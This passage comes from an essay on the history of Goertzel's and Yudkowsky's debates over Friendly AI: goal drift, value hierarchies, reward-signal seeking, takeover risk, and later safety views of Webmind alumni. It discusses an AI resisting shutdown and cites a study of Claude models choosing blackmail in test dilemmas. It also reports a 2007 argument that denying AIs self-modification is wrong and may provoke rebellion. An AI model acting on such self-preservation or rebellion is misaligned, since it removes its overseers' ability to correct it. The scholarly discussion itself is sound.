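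However, a changed link can be an improvement. A child who learns that a well-meant lie can hurt someone has changed what "kind" means to them, and understands kindness better. An AI that blocked every such change couldn't learn, and to allow only the improvements, it would need to understand Friendliness well enough to recognize them. Goertzel's argument therefore shows that an unchanged node guarantees nothing, but not that its meaning will get worse.

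Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this problem in 2001. He imagined an AI that stores its idea of Friendliness in a concept labeled G0025. If the AI's aim is "to achieve the content of concept G0025", someone could replace that content with anything and the description of the aim would still be true. He wanted the AI to aim at something outside itself, which G0025 only approximates. It would then treat a change in the concept as a possible loss of accuracy and look for evidence to correct it.

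This is a good answer to isolated errors. Yudkowsky argued that an AI learns from an innocent mistake and becomes less likely to repeat it, so such mistakes should become rarer as it gets smarter. The answer is weaker against drift across the whole network, because "programmer", "evidence" and "mistake" are concepts too, and their meanings could shift along with Friendliness. If the AI's idea of whose opinion counts has changed, more evidence may not correct it. Goertzel added that a superhuman AI might find a way to keep meanings fixed, but by then its idea of Friendliness could already differ from its programmers'.

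### Continual contact with people

Goertzel thought it quite possible that an evolving Novamente's idea of Friendliness would stay acceptable to humans only through constant involvement with people who reinforced it. People tend to keep the same definitions as those they often deal with, which he considered a key part of culture. An AI in a community of friendly humans would be more likely to keep defining Friendliness as they did, though he didn't claim that this was certain to work.

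The remedy's success would depend heavily on how fast the AI revises itself relative to how often people correct it. Suppose that after each revision in the example, contact with people restores a tenth of the links that differ from the originals. The share of original links then levels off at about 79% instead of falling towards zero. If the AI revises itself ten times between corrections, the share levels off at only about 30%. The remedy therefore fits the slow growth Goertzel expected much better than the rapid rise Yudkowsky feared.

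It also depends on who the AI spends its time with. In his letters of January 2001, Goertzel had expected AIs to find one another more interesting than humans. If they spent most of their time together, the same cultural process would stabilize whatever "friendly" had come to mean among them. People who dealt with them every day might adopt that meaning too.

### The objection to a concrete goal at the top

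In an essay that May, Goertzel (2002) asked which moral systems were likely to survive among AIs, and how to build AIs that would follow a particular one. He briefly considered copying a human brain into a computer, which would give the AI human values to start from, but also human aggression and selfishness. He also saw no reason in principle why people couldn't breed artificial organisms for compassion. But he was mainly interested in AIs that engineers design, like his own.

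He rejected fixed moral rules for these, because an AI might delete a rule when it rewrote itself, or keep the rule and reinterpret its words. He also believed that intelligence depends on fluid self-organization and can't operate by applying a set of rules, so a design rigid enough to preserve moral rules probably wouldn't be very intelligent.

Nearly all human cultures value human life, which he called a basic value, but they derive very different rules from it. Most Americans, for example, accepted capital punishment, which many other countries considered barbaric. Since people with the same biology disagree this much, he saw no reason to expect an AI built on different principles to arrive at the moral rules of modern Western culture.

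Yudkowsky also rejected fixed rules, and Goertzel acknowledged this. His objection was to the position of Friendliness in the design, and it runs as follows:

1. In a dual network, the more abstract items are higher up, and they largely control the more concrete ones below them.
2. Being good to humans is a fairly concrete value, yet Yudkowsky puts it above more general ones, such as creating new ideas.
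3. The dual network is an attractor for complex systems, so self-modification will before long rearrange an AI's values into that form.
4. A hierarchy of values with the wrong form will therefore go through "a total upheaval".

He added that it would be unnatural for a radically nonhuman mind to put Friendliness to humans first. An AI whose basic value was life in general might regard human life as one form of life among many, much as people regard the lives of cows.

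Goertzel admitted that the dual network was only a hypothesis, and he had never proved that it was an attractor. He also wrote that nobody had the mathematics or science to estimate how likely Friendliness was to fail. Yudkowsky apparently thought the probability of failure was fairly low, while Goertzel thought it was extremely high.

In an exchange on SL4 on 3 May, Goertzel had compared goal systems to the weather. He told Yudkowsky that people's intuitions about the stability of complex systems were very likely to be wrong, and that the real study of goal systems would probably have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. This is a fair reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence, and an equally good reason to doubt the third step of Goertzel's own argument, which predicts where a complex system will settle.

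Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI makes choices, and that anyone who sees only random drift is overlooking the forces that work against drift. The two descriptions are compatible, since a mind that chooses its own changes is also a complex system. The important question is whether its choices correct errors faster than new ones accumulate, which neither of them could measure.

### Easy values and hard values

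Goertzel proposed putting broad values at the top of the hierarchy and more specific ones, including being good to humans, below them. Programmers would wire in as many of the top values as they could and teach the rest. He thought some values would be easy to wire in, including creating new patterns, keeping a diverse set of patterns, preserving old ones that had proved useful, and staying healthy. He thought values involving life and happiness, including human happiness, would be hard to wire in.

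In Novamente the easy values fed into an object called the PleasureNode, loosely equivalent to the brain signals that produce pleasure. The system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction, which rose when the system created, diversified or preserved patterns. Actions that bring the most pleasure over a minute may not bring the most over a year, so Goertzel expected this goal to branch into many subgoals, often with no obvious connection to pleasure. He distinguished pleasure from the system's happiness, which was a complex pattern of activity across the whole network.

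Goertzel thought an AI could in theory manage without a basic value of staying healthy, because it could work out that it had to keep running to do any good. But his team had found that early prototypes needed the value. A young system has to treat running out of memory as bad without first deriving this from the long-run good of the universe. He suggested that programmers might be able to remove the value later.

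Programmers couldn't give a new system a hard value, such as feeling pleasure when people were happy, because it had no concept of a happy person. Humans are born with brain circuitry for tasks like reading faces, but Novamente had nothing comparable. Once the system had learned the concept, programmers could try to connect it to the PleasureNode, but the concept would be spread over many nodes and links, so they would have trouble finding it and might alter it by connecting it. Goertzel also suspected that later self-modifications would undo the connection.

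So he preferred teaching. Teachers would directly raise the system's pleasure when it was near living things or happy people, until it learned to value them. This required vision, hearing and the ability to read emotions, which the team had put off for at least a couple of years. He warned that without these abilities, an AI could become superhumanly intelligent but be unable to tell whether a person was happy, and could devote itself to mathematics or astronomical data.

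The teaching might also go wrong in a way that Yudkowsky had described in 2001. Suppose a system likes loud noises and notices that lightning accompanies thunder. If its liking spreads by association, it will come to like flashes too and start flashing its monitor, though this makes no noise. A Novamente that felt pleasure around happy people might likewise become attached to smiles. Better prediction wouldn't necessarily help, because a system that worked out exactly what caused its pleasure would find that the cause was the teacher's control over the PleasureNode.

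In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats a programmer's approval as evidence about the goal and doesn't seek it for its own sake. That is a real advantage if it works, but he warned that a careless version would pursue whatever signals could adjust its goals, which is much the same failure as seeking approval for its own sake.

Even if the easy values lasted forever, they wouldn't protect people by themselves. An AI could create, diversify and preserve patterns in a world without people, because the old patterns it was supposed to preserve were those that had been useful to the AI. Goertzel wrote that whether a system would keep its original values as it revised itself beyond human understanding was "anybody's guess". He guessed that the easy values were more likely to last, and that the hard ones, which people would depend on most, had "at least a prayer of survival" under suitable basic values.

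### Yudkowsky's reply

On 6 May 2002, in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, Yudkowsky (2002) responded to the claim that more abstract values belong at the top. He thought Goertzel had confused the structure of events with the structure of categories. "Mammal" is above "dog" in a hierarchy of categories because every dog is a mammal. Driving to work is above opening the car door in a hierarchy of goals because opening the door is a step toward driving, even though it isn't a kind of driving. Similarly, self-improvement can be a more abstract idea than helping people and still be a means of helping them.

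Novamente's design gives this criticism some support. In the March draft, Goertzel had proposed to mark a goal as a subgoal of Friendliness with an inheritance link, the kind that ran from "dog" to "mammal" in Webmind. But a means often comes well before its end, as when someone opens a car door in the morning to drive to work and is paid later. This weakens a defense he could have given, that the situations in which the AI achieves the subgoal are mostly situations in which it is being Friendly.

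Yudkowsky also argued that goals tend to involve categories at an intermediate level of abstraction, which psychologists call basic-level categories, such as "chair". People can picture a chair in general but not furniture in general, and they sit on nearly all chairs in the same way. He suggested that people choose goals at this level because they are easy to think about, and because evolution has fitted human minds to the regularities most useful to them. He thought that much of Friendliness was at this level for humans and could come to be for an AI. If it turned out to be highly abstract, programmers could still keep it stable by linking it to concrete examples and giving the AI feedback, even just by pressing a yes/no button.

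The reply's point about basic-level categories is weaker than its distinction between means and categories, because it mostly concerns subgoals. People may pursue chairs and meals for the sake of something much more abstract. The distinction refutes the first step of Goertzel's argument unless he can show that the hierarchy of means matches the hierarchy of categories. He believed it does, since the dual network is supposed to align control with association throughout the mind. But then his argument is only as strong as the dual network theory, and a mind that organized its concepts that way could still have almost any goal as its highest.

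Human values are hard to reconcile with Goertzel's proposal. He wrote that valuing oneself extremely highly is obviously a basic human value, and that protecting children may be another. Valuing one particular person above everyone else is about as concrete as a value can be. The human mind was his main example of a dual network, yet people keep such values for life while learning a great deal. He could have replied that evolution put those values there and that people can't rewrite their own brains. Those differences are a reason to be cautious about comparing people with an AI, but they aren't evidence that an AI would keep or lose values according to how abstract they were.

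### Abstract values and measurable ones

Goertzel's argument about the drift of meaning is stronger than his argument about abstraction, but it also counts against his own proposal. If a concept's meaning depends on its links, the meaning of "life" can drift as easily as that of "Friendliness". It may drift more easily, because a more general concept probably has more links.

The easy values do have some protection because code can calculate them without using the rest of the network, not because they are abstract. Goertzel described the easy values as the very abstract ones, but he also treated the system's own health as easy to define, while remarking that staying healthy isn't a particularly abstract notion. Health is easy to define because a program can measure its memory use. Compassion is far more abstract, but nobody knew how to write a formula for it.

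A formula is safe only as long as the AI doesn't change it. The amount of pattern in something also depends on how one measures simplicity, and an AI might well revise that measure as it learned. Even if the formula stayed the same, the system could score well by filling its memory with varied but trivial patterns. Programmers would then have a stable, easily checked value that had little to do with what they wanted.

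Experiments on language models have since partly tested Goertzel's preference for teaching broad values rather than narrow rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude models took a harmful option, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in those cases also reasoned about its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and that model also did better on a broader assessment. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first learn from documents about different principles.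 This is good evidence that principles and reasons generalize better than cases alone. It isn't evidence for the dual network, since the principles in the Claude study came from a detailed account of how Claude should behave, not from a few abstract values such as diversity. Nor do the studies test self-modification, since none of the models rewrote itself. The improvements lasted through a further round of training, but the researchers designed that round to make the models less harmful. Goertzel and Yudkowsky were arguing about an AI that chooses its own changes and judges each one by standards that earlier changes may have altered.

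## What Webmind's builders later thought about safety

In 2002 Goertzel guessed that Yudkowsky's design for a Friendly AI would almost certainly fail. Over the next decade he became more hopeful about the outcome, though he still doubted that anyone could guarantee an AI's behavior. Among his former colleagues, Pei Wang also favored pressing ahead, while Shane Legg came to see advanced AI as the century's greatest risk. Neither seems to have reached his view through the psynet model.

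### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the Singularity Institute, the research organization that Yudkowsky had co-founded, helped fund OpenCog, an open-source AI project that began with code from Novamente. Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute, but gave it up after the institute moved away from OpenCog. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were commenting on his blog that his work would kill everyone if it succeeded.

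He replied that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). The "Scary Idea" is his name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He couldn't find a clear written argument for it, so he put one together from claims he had often heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
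2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly end up with little respect for them.
3. Once AIs reach a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. The AI would improve itself so fast that people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

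Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He considered human values fairly robust, because they have changed over time and already take many forms. But all those forms are human, so their variety doesn't show that an AI's values would be acceptable if programmers left something out. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected gradual progress up to that point.

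He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. As in October 2000, though, he worried more about malicious people using AIs than about AIs going wrong by themselves.

He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe. A proof would have to assume a theory of physics, which scientists might later revise, and would need a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any AI running on realistic hardware would have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He attributed this to limited computing resources rather than to intelligence itself, because he had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, but that needed far too much computing power to build.

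He wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, and study their ethics along with their thinking, rather than wait for a proof. People could then use the resulting theory to decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would prevent dangerous technology. He had told Yudkowsky much the same in 2002. The plan is sensible for problems that appear early, but it does less to address his worry of January 2001 that the distant descendants of friendly AIs might not be friendly.

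### What he still believed about emergence

Earlier that month, Goertzel wrote in a post on what fast progress would cost that he had been refining the same AI design since about 1996 and had learned from Webmind what to do and what to avoid. About 40% of the design existed in software, but he added that 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of a brain's abilities, particularly as his company had chosen the parts useful for its commercial projects. He evidently still expected general intelligence to come from combining the parts.

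After the "primordial soup" programs of the 1990s failed, he no longer expected the parts of a mind to organize themselves. In November 2010 he called it "very naive" to think that a good architecture for a mind would emerge from simple artificial-life experiments.

OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, combines design and self-organization in a similar way. Its developers chose the main components, but Hyperon keeps knowledge and programs in a single network, and programs can rewrite other parts of that network, including other programs, much as magicians transform one another in the psynet model. Goertzel had also founded SingularityNET, the organization behind Hyperon, by the time of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020).

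### Goals that a mind might outgrow

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated these questions with Goertzel by correspondence in early 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel imagined an AI whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and by that definition such an AI could be highly intelligent. He still used the definition in his work, but the AI's goal seemed "stupid" to him, so he now thought the definition missed something.

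Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by the standard of other goals. He thought an AI with that goal was unlikely to change it, however intelligent the AI became.

Goertzel replied that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation. A real AI would therefore have to do much of its thinking through implicit processes that interact with the outside world, and it might naturally drift away from some goals and toward others. He suggested calling a goal stupid if an intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it while interacting freely with the world and able to revise its top-level goals. He admitted he had no rigorous argument that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid in this sense.

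This is the attractor argument of January 2001 with a more comforting conclusion. Goertzel had then expected AIs to drift into indifference to humans, and now he expected them to drift away from monstrous goals. Both could happen, since an AI could abandon a monstrous goal and still care nothing for people. The argument is reassuring only if AIs tend to drift toward goals that leave room for humans. His 2010 essay suggested a possible reason they might, which is that great intelligence may bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, but he wasn't at all certain of it.

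In January 2001 Goertzel had expected distinct AIs to compete for resources, but he later changed his mind. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals. Goertzel accepted this for a population of competing AIs, but he now doubted that the future would look like that. He mentioned the possibility of a "mindplex", a network of minds less separate than human ones. Omohundro's worry doesn't depend on competition, however. The AI in the Goldbach example has no rivals, and it still has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

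Goertzel had a stronger argument about random minds. He recalled that several people at the institute had defended the Scary Idea by saying that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody proposed to build one. He wanted to give an AI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care. This answers the first claim in his list but not the second, because the builders could still get the values slightly wrong.

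Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him, and he promised to write up whatever case held up. Before the end of March, an informal draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012), addressed Goertzel's point about random minds. A commenter on the dialogue thought the case was already simple: a hard takeoff makes the AI immensely powerful, its goals become fixed once it understands its own workings, and people then lose whatever they value that isn't covered by those goals. Goertzel's idea of drift contradicts the second step. If he was right, the AI's goals might not last, whether they were good or flawed to begin with.

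### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel set out his practical advice in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), written with Joel Pitt, who worked with him on OpenCog. They argue that developers probably cannot guarantee friendliness but can still make it significantly more likely than not. Several of their recommendations go back to ideas Goertzel had during or soon after the Webmind years.

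| Recommendation | Connection with Goertzel's earlier ideas |
|---|---|
| Enable the AI to learn several kinds of ethical knowledge | Slight: habits of attention help to preserve what it learns |
| Teach it ethics in stages suited to its development | Close: in 2002 he preferred teaching to wiring in values |
| Give it stable, hierarchical goals | Mixed: the goals are explicit, but sit in a network of concepts |
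| Keep early self-improvement slow and involve people | Close: his 2002 remedy for drifting concepts |
| Link it tightly to the global brain | Direct: the article cites his 2001 book on the subject |
| Build consensus among people who disagree | Slight: it draws mainly on work on negotiation and creativity |
| Create a community of AIs that support one another | Close: the compassionate Webminds of 2000, though the article credits Omohundro |
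| Develop AI and the theory of its ethics together | Slight |
| Develop advanced AI sooner, not later | None |

The psynet model shows most clearly in the advice about goals. Goertzel and Pitt say an AI should have one or more top goals, derive subgoals from them, and spend a significant share of its activity explicitly pursuing them. They deliberately departed from the human mind here because people with great power often behave badly. This advice is closer to Yudkowsky's design than Goertzel's 2002 essay was.

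But they also wanted to embed the top goals in a network of related concepts. If something removed a goal, the surrounding concepts might still influence the AI in much the same way, just as a self-producing group of magicians can survive the loss of a member. However, Goertzel had warned in March 2002 that changes in those concepts can also alter what the goal means.

OpenCog had not yet tested this advice. Its characters in virtual worlds sought energy, certainty and company, motives based on a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they hadn't chosen these motives to promote friendliness.

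If one AI in the community starts to behave badly, the others correct it, which is the job Goertzel gave to ostracism in 2000. This works better when AIs can easily read one another's minds, which favors systems that store knowledge as explicit logical statements. OpenCog combined logic with something more like a network of attractors, and a planned method for translating thoughts between copies of the system didn't exist yet. The emergent concepts that Goertzel valued would therefore make the AIs harder for one another to police.

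Goertzel and Pitt expected the nine measures to work best in combination. As an illustration, if each independently cut the risk of disaster by a tenth, together they would leave 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the original risk. But a hard takeoff could defeat three of them at once (slow growth, the community and the gradual development of theory), and the other six would leave about 53%.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that AGI should be developed soon because computers and software tools keep improving, so the same ideas would produce slower progress in 2012 than ten years later. Researchers who started early would have more time to work out the ethics as they went. But Goertzel and Pitt also expected exciting results to attract more resources to AGI, which would speed it up. They hoped ethics research would get more resources too. Their argument holds only if ethics gains at least as much as AGI does,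 and they gave no reason to expect that.

They also leaned toward open development, because they distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. Such a group could fall under someone else's control, or a member could defect. They acknowledged that terrorists could copy open code, and that nobody could weigh these dangers rigorously. Goertzel returned to the question in *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. According to Goertzel, Bostrom wanted advanced AI to be heavily regulated, and perhaps restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers.

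### Teaching ethics by example

Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, another of Goertzel's Webmind colleagues, wrote with him in 2007 about how to teach young AIs. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, start from the Golden Rule and apply it in both directions, so that people must also treat AIs as they would want AIs to treat them. They propose that an ethical agent should balance five aims:

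- to act in ways it would like others to imitate
- to act on principles that others can understand
- to have seen many examples of any principle it is expected to follow
- to act on principles that it would be happy to see as universal laws
- to keep its principles roughly consistent with one another

Webmind's builders expected early AIs to learn largely by imitation, so they thought an AI could become immoral by watching its teachers break their own rules, even if nobody mistreated it. They also thought it deeply wrong to deprive an AI of its freedom, including the freedom to modify itself, and warned that an oppressed AI might rebel. They thought the only ethical way to prevent self-modification was to build an AI that could not modify itself and did not want to. They doubted this would work, since an intelligent AI could learn programming just as people do.

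Yudkowsky could have objected that an AI needn't resent oppression as humans do. In January 2001 Goertzel had agreed with him that AIs wouldn't need human aggression. But an AI that learns by imitating people might acquire resentment anyway, so the 2007 warning is more plausible for the kind of AI Bugaj and Goertzel had in mind.

Some of this reappears in the advice Goertzel and Pitt gave in their article, including the demand that teachers follow their own principles. The philosopher Cox (2015) responded to that article in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*. Cox shares its aim of improving the odds of friendly AI but argues that mainstream ethics is poor material for teaching an AI. According to Cox, the main ethical theories contradict one another, so a superintelligent student might well conclude that ethics is merely relative and that it has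 no reason to be friendly.

Cox also objects to the Golden Rule, because people are often wrong about what someone very different from them wants. He prefers a "Rainbow Rule" of treating others as they wish to be treated. In practice this means asking them, so he would teach AIs to negotiate instead of working out the right answer alone.

Cox's example comes from a Harvard ethics class. A doctor has four patients who each need a different organ, and one healthy patient whose organs could save them all. A student suggested taking the organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway. The professor replied that this spoiled the point of the example, but Cox thinks an AI should learn exactly this kind of thinking.

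The criticism applies to the nine-point plan's description of ethical maturity, which relies partly on the Golden Rule and Kant's principle of acting only on rules that could be universal laws. It applies less to the plan's call for consensus among people who disagree, which is close to Cox's own approach. Cox acknowledges that negotiation also has a limit, citing ancient Athens's demand that the much weaker island of Melos surrender. An AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to bargain with them.

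### Wang and Legg

Pei Wang, Webmind's research director, has held that an AI's motives depend on its experience and education as well as its design. In his online guide, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), last updated in February 2026, he writes that crucial questions about AGI's safety remain open and concludes that research should speed up to answer them. He attributes some common fears to misconceptions about what AGI is.

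This is close to Goertzel's position, but Wang argues for building a mind by starting with a single technique and extending it step by step, whereas Goertzel's designs combine many different components in one architecture. Wang can therefore favor pressing ahead without assuming that intelligence emerges from such a combination. His conclusion has the same weakness as the ninth recommendation, since faster research helps only if knowledge about safety keeps up with the AIs' abilities.

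Shane Legg was a senior software engineer at Webmind from September 1999 to May 2001, according to Stackforce's *Shane Legg*. He later earned a doctorate at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and co-founded DeepMind. In September 2006 he published two blog posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" and "Unprovability of friendly AI". Nintil's *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* reports that he thought he had the outline of a proof that nobody could prove an AI friendly, but that the proof "wasn't solid".

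Legg (2006) has a sounder result in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, about programs that predict the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such program P, a slightly longer program can run P and always output the opposite of its prediction, so P gets every item in that sequence wrong. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. But a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a fixed set of axioms can't prove that any particular program is much more complex than the axioms are. So above a moderate level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that a given program can learn to predict every sequence up to that level, even if it can.

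The result limits only proofs that an AI is powerful. As a reader of Nintil's post pointed out, researchers could still try to prove that an AI is safe if it is powerful. Legg's reasons for doubting such proofs also have little to do with the psynet model. He argued from the length of programs, while Goertzel argued from the unpredictability of practical minds.

Legg took the danger more seriously than Goertzel did. Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, probably from around 2007 or 2008, lists the safety of advanced AI among Legg's research interests. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that Legg ended a talk that year with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. *What is superintelligence?* (2016) quotes him as calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century" and adds that DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board when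 Google bought it. Both Legg and Goertzel went on building AI, so they differed more over how large the danger was than over whether to do the work.

### Reading the later statements back

Four people's views can't represent those of a company that once had a staff of 130, and Bugaj's essay isn't independent of Goertzel, who co-wrote it. In 2010, Cassio Pennachin was still Goertzel's chosen partner for running an AGI project, which suggests they agreed about the engineering but is little evidence of Pennachin's views on safety.

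Later statements are most useful where they match something written at the time. Goertzel expressed concern about malicious users in both 2000 and 2010, so he probably held that concern throughout. Later statements can mislead when read alone. Someone who read only the 2012 dialogue might conclude that Goertzel had never expected AIs to compete for resources, but he had predicted it in his letters of January 2001.

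Legg's 2006 argument is weak evidence of what he thought at Webmind, because it comes from research he began in 2003. The letters of October 2000 and January 2001 are much better evidence of what Goertzel thought there than anything he wrote later, but they date from the company's last six months and may not reflect what he believed when he founded it.
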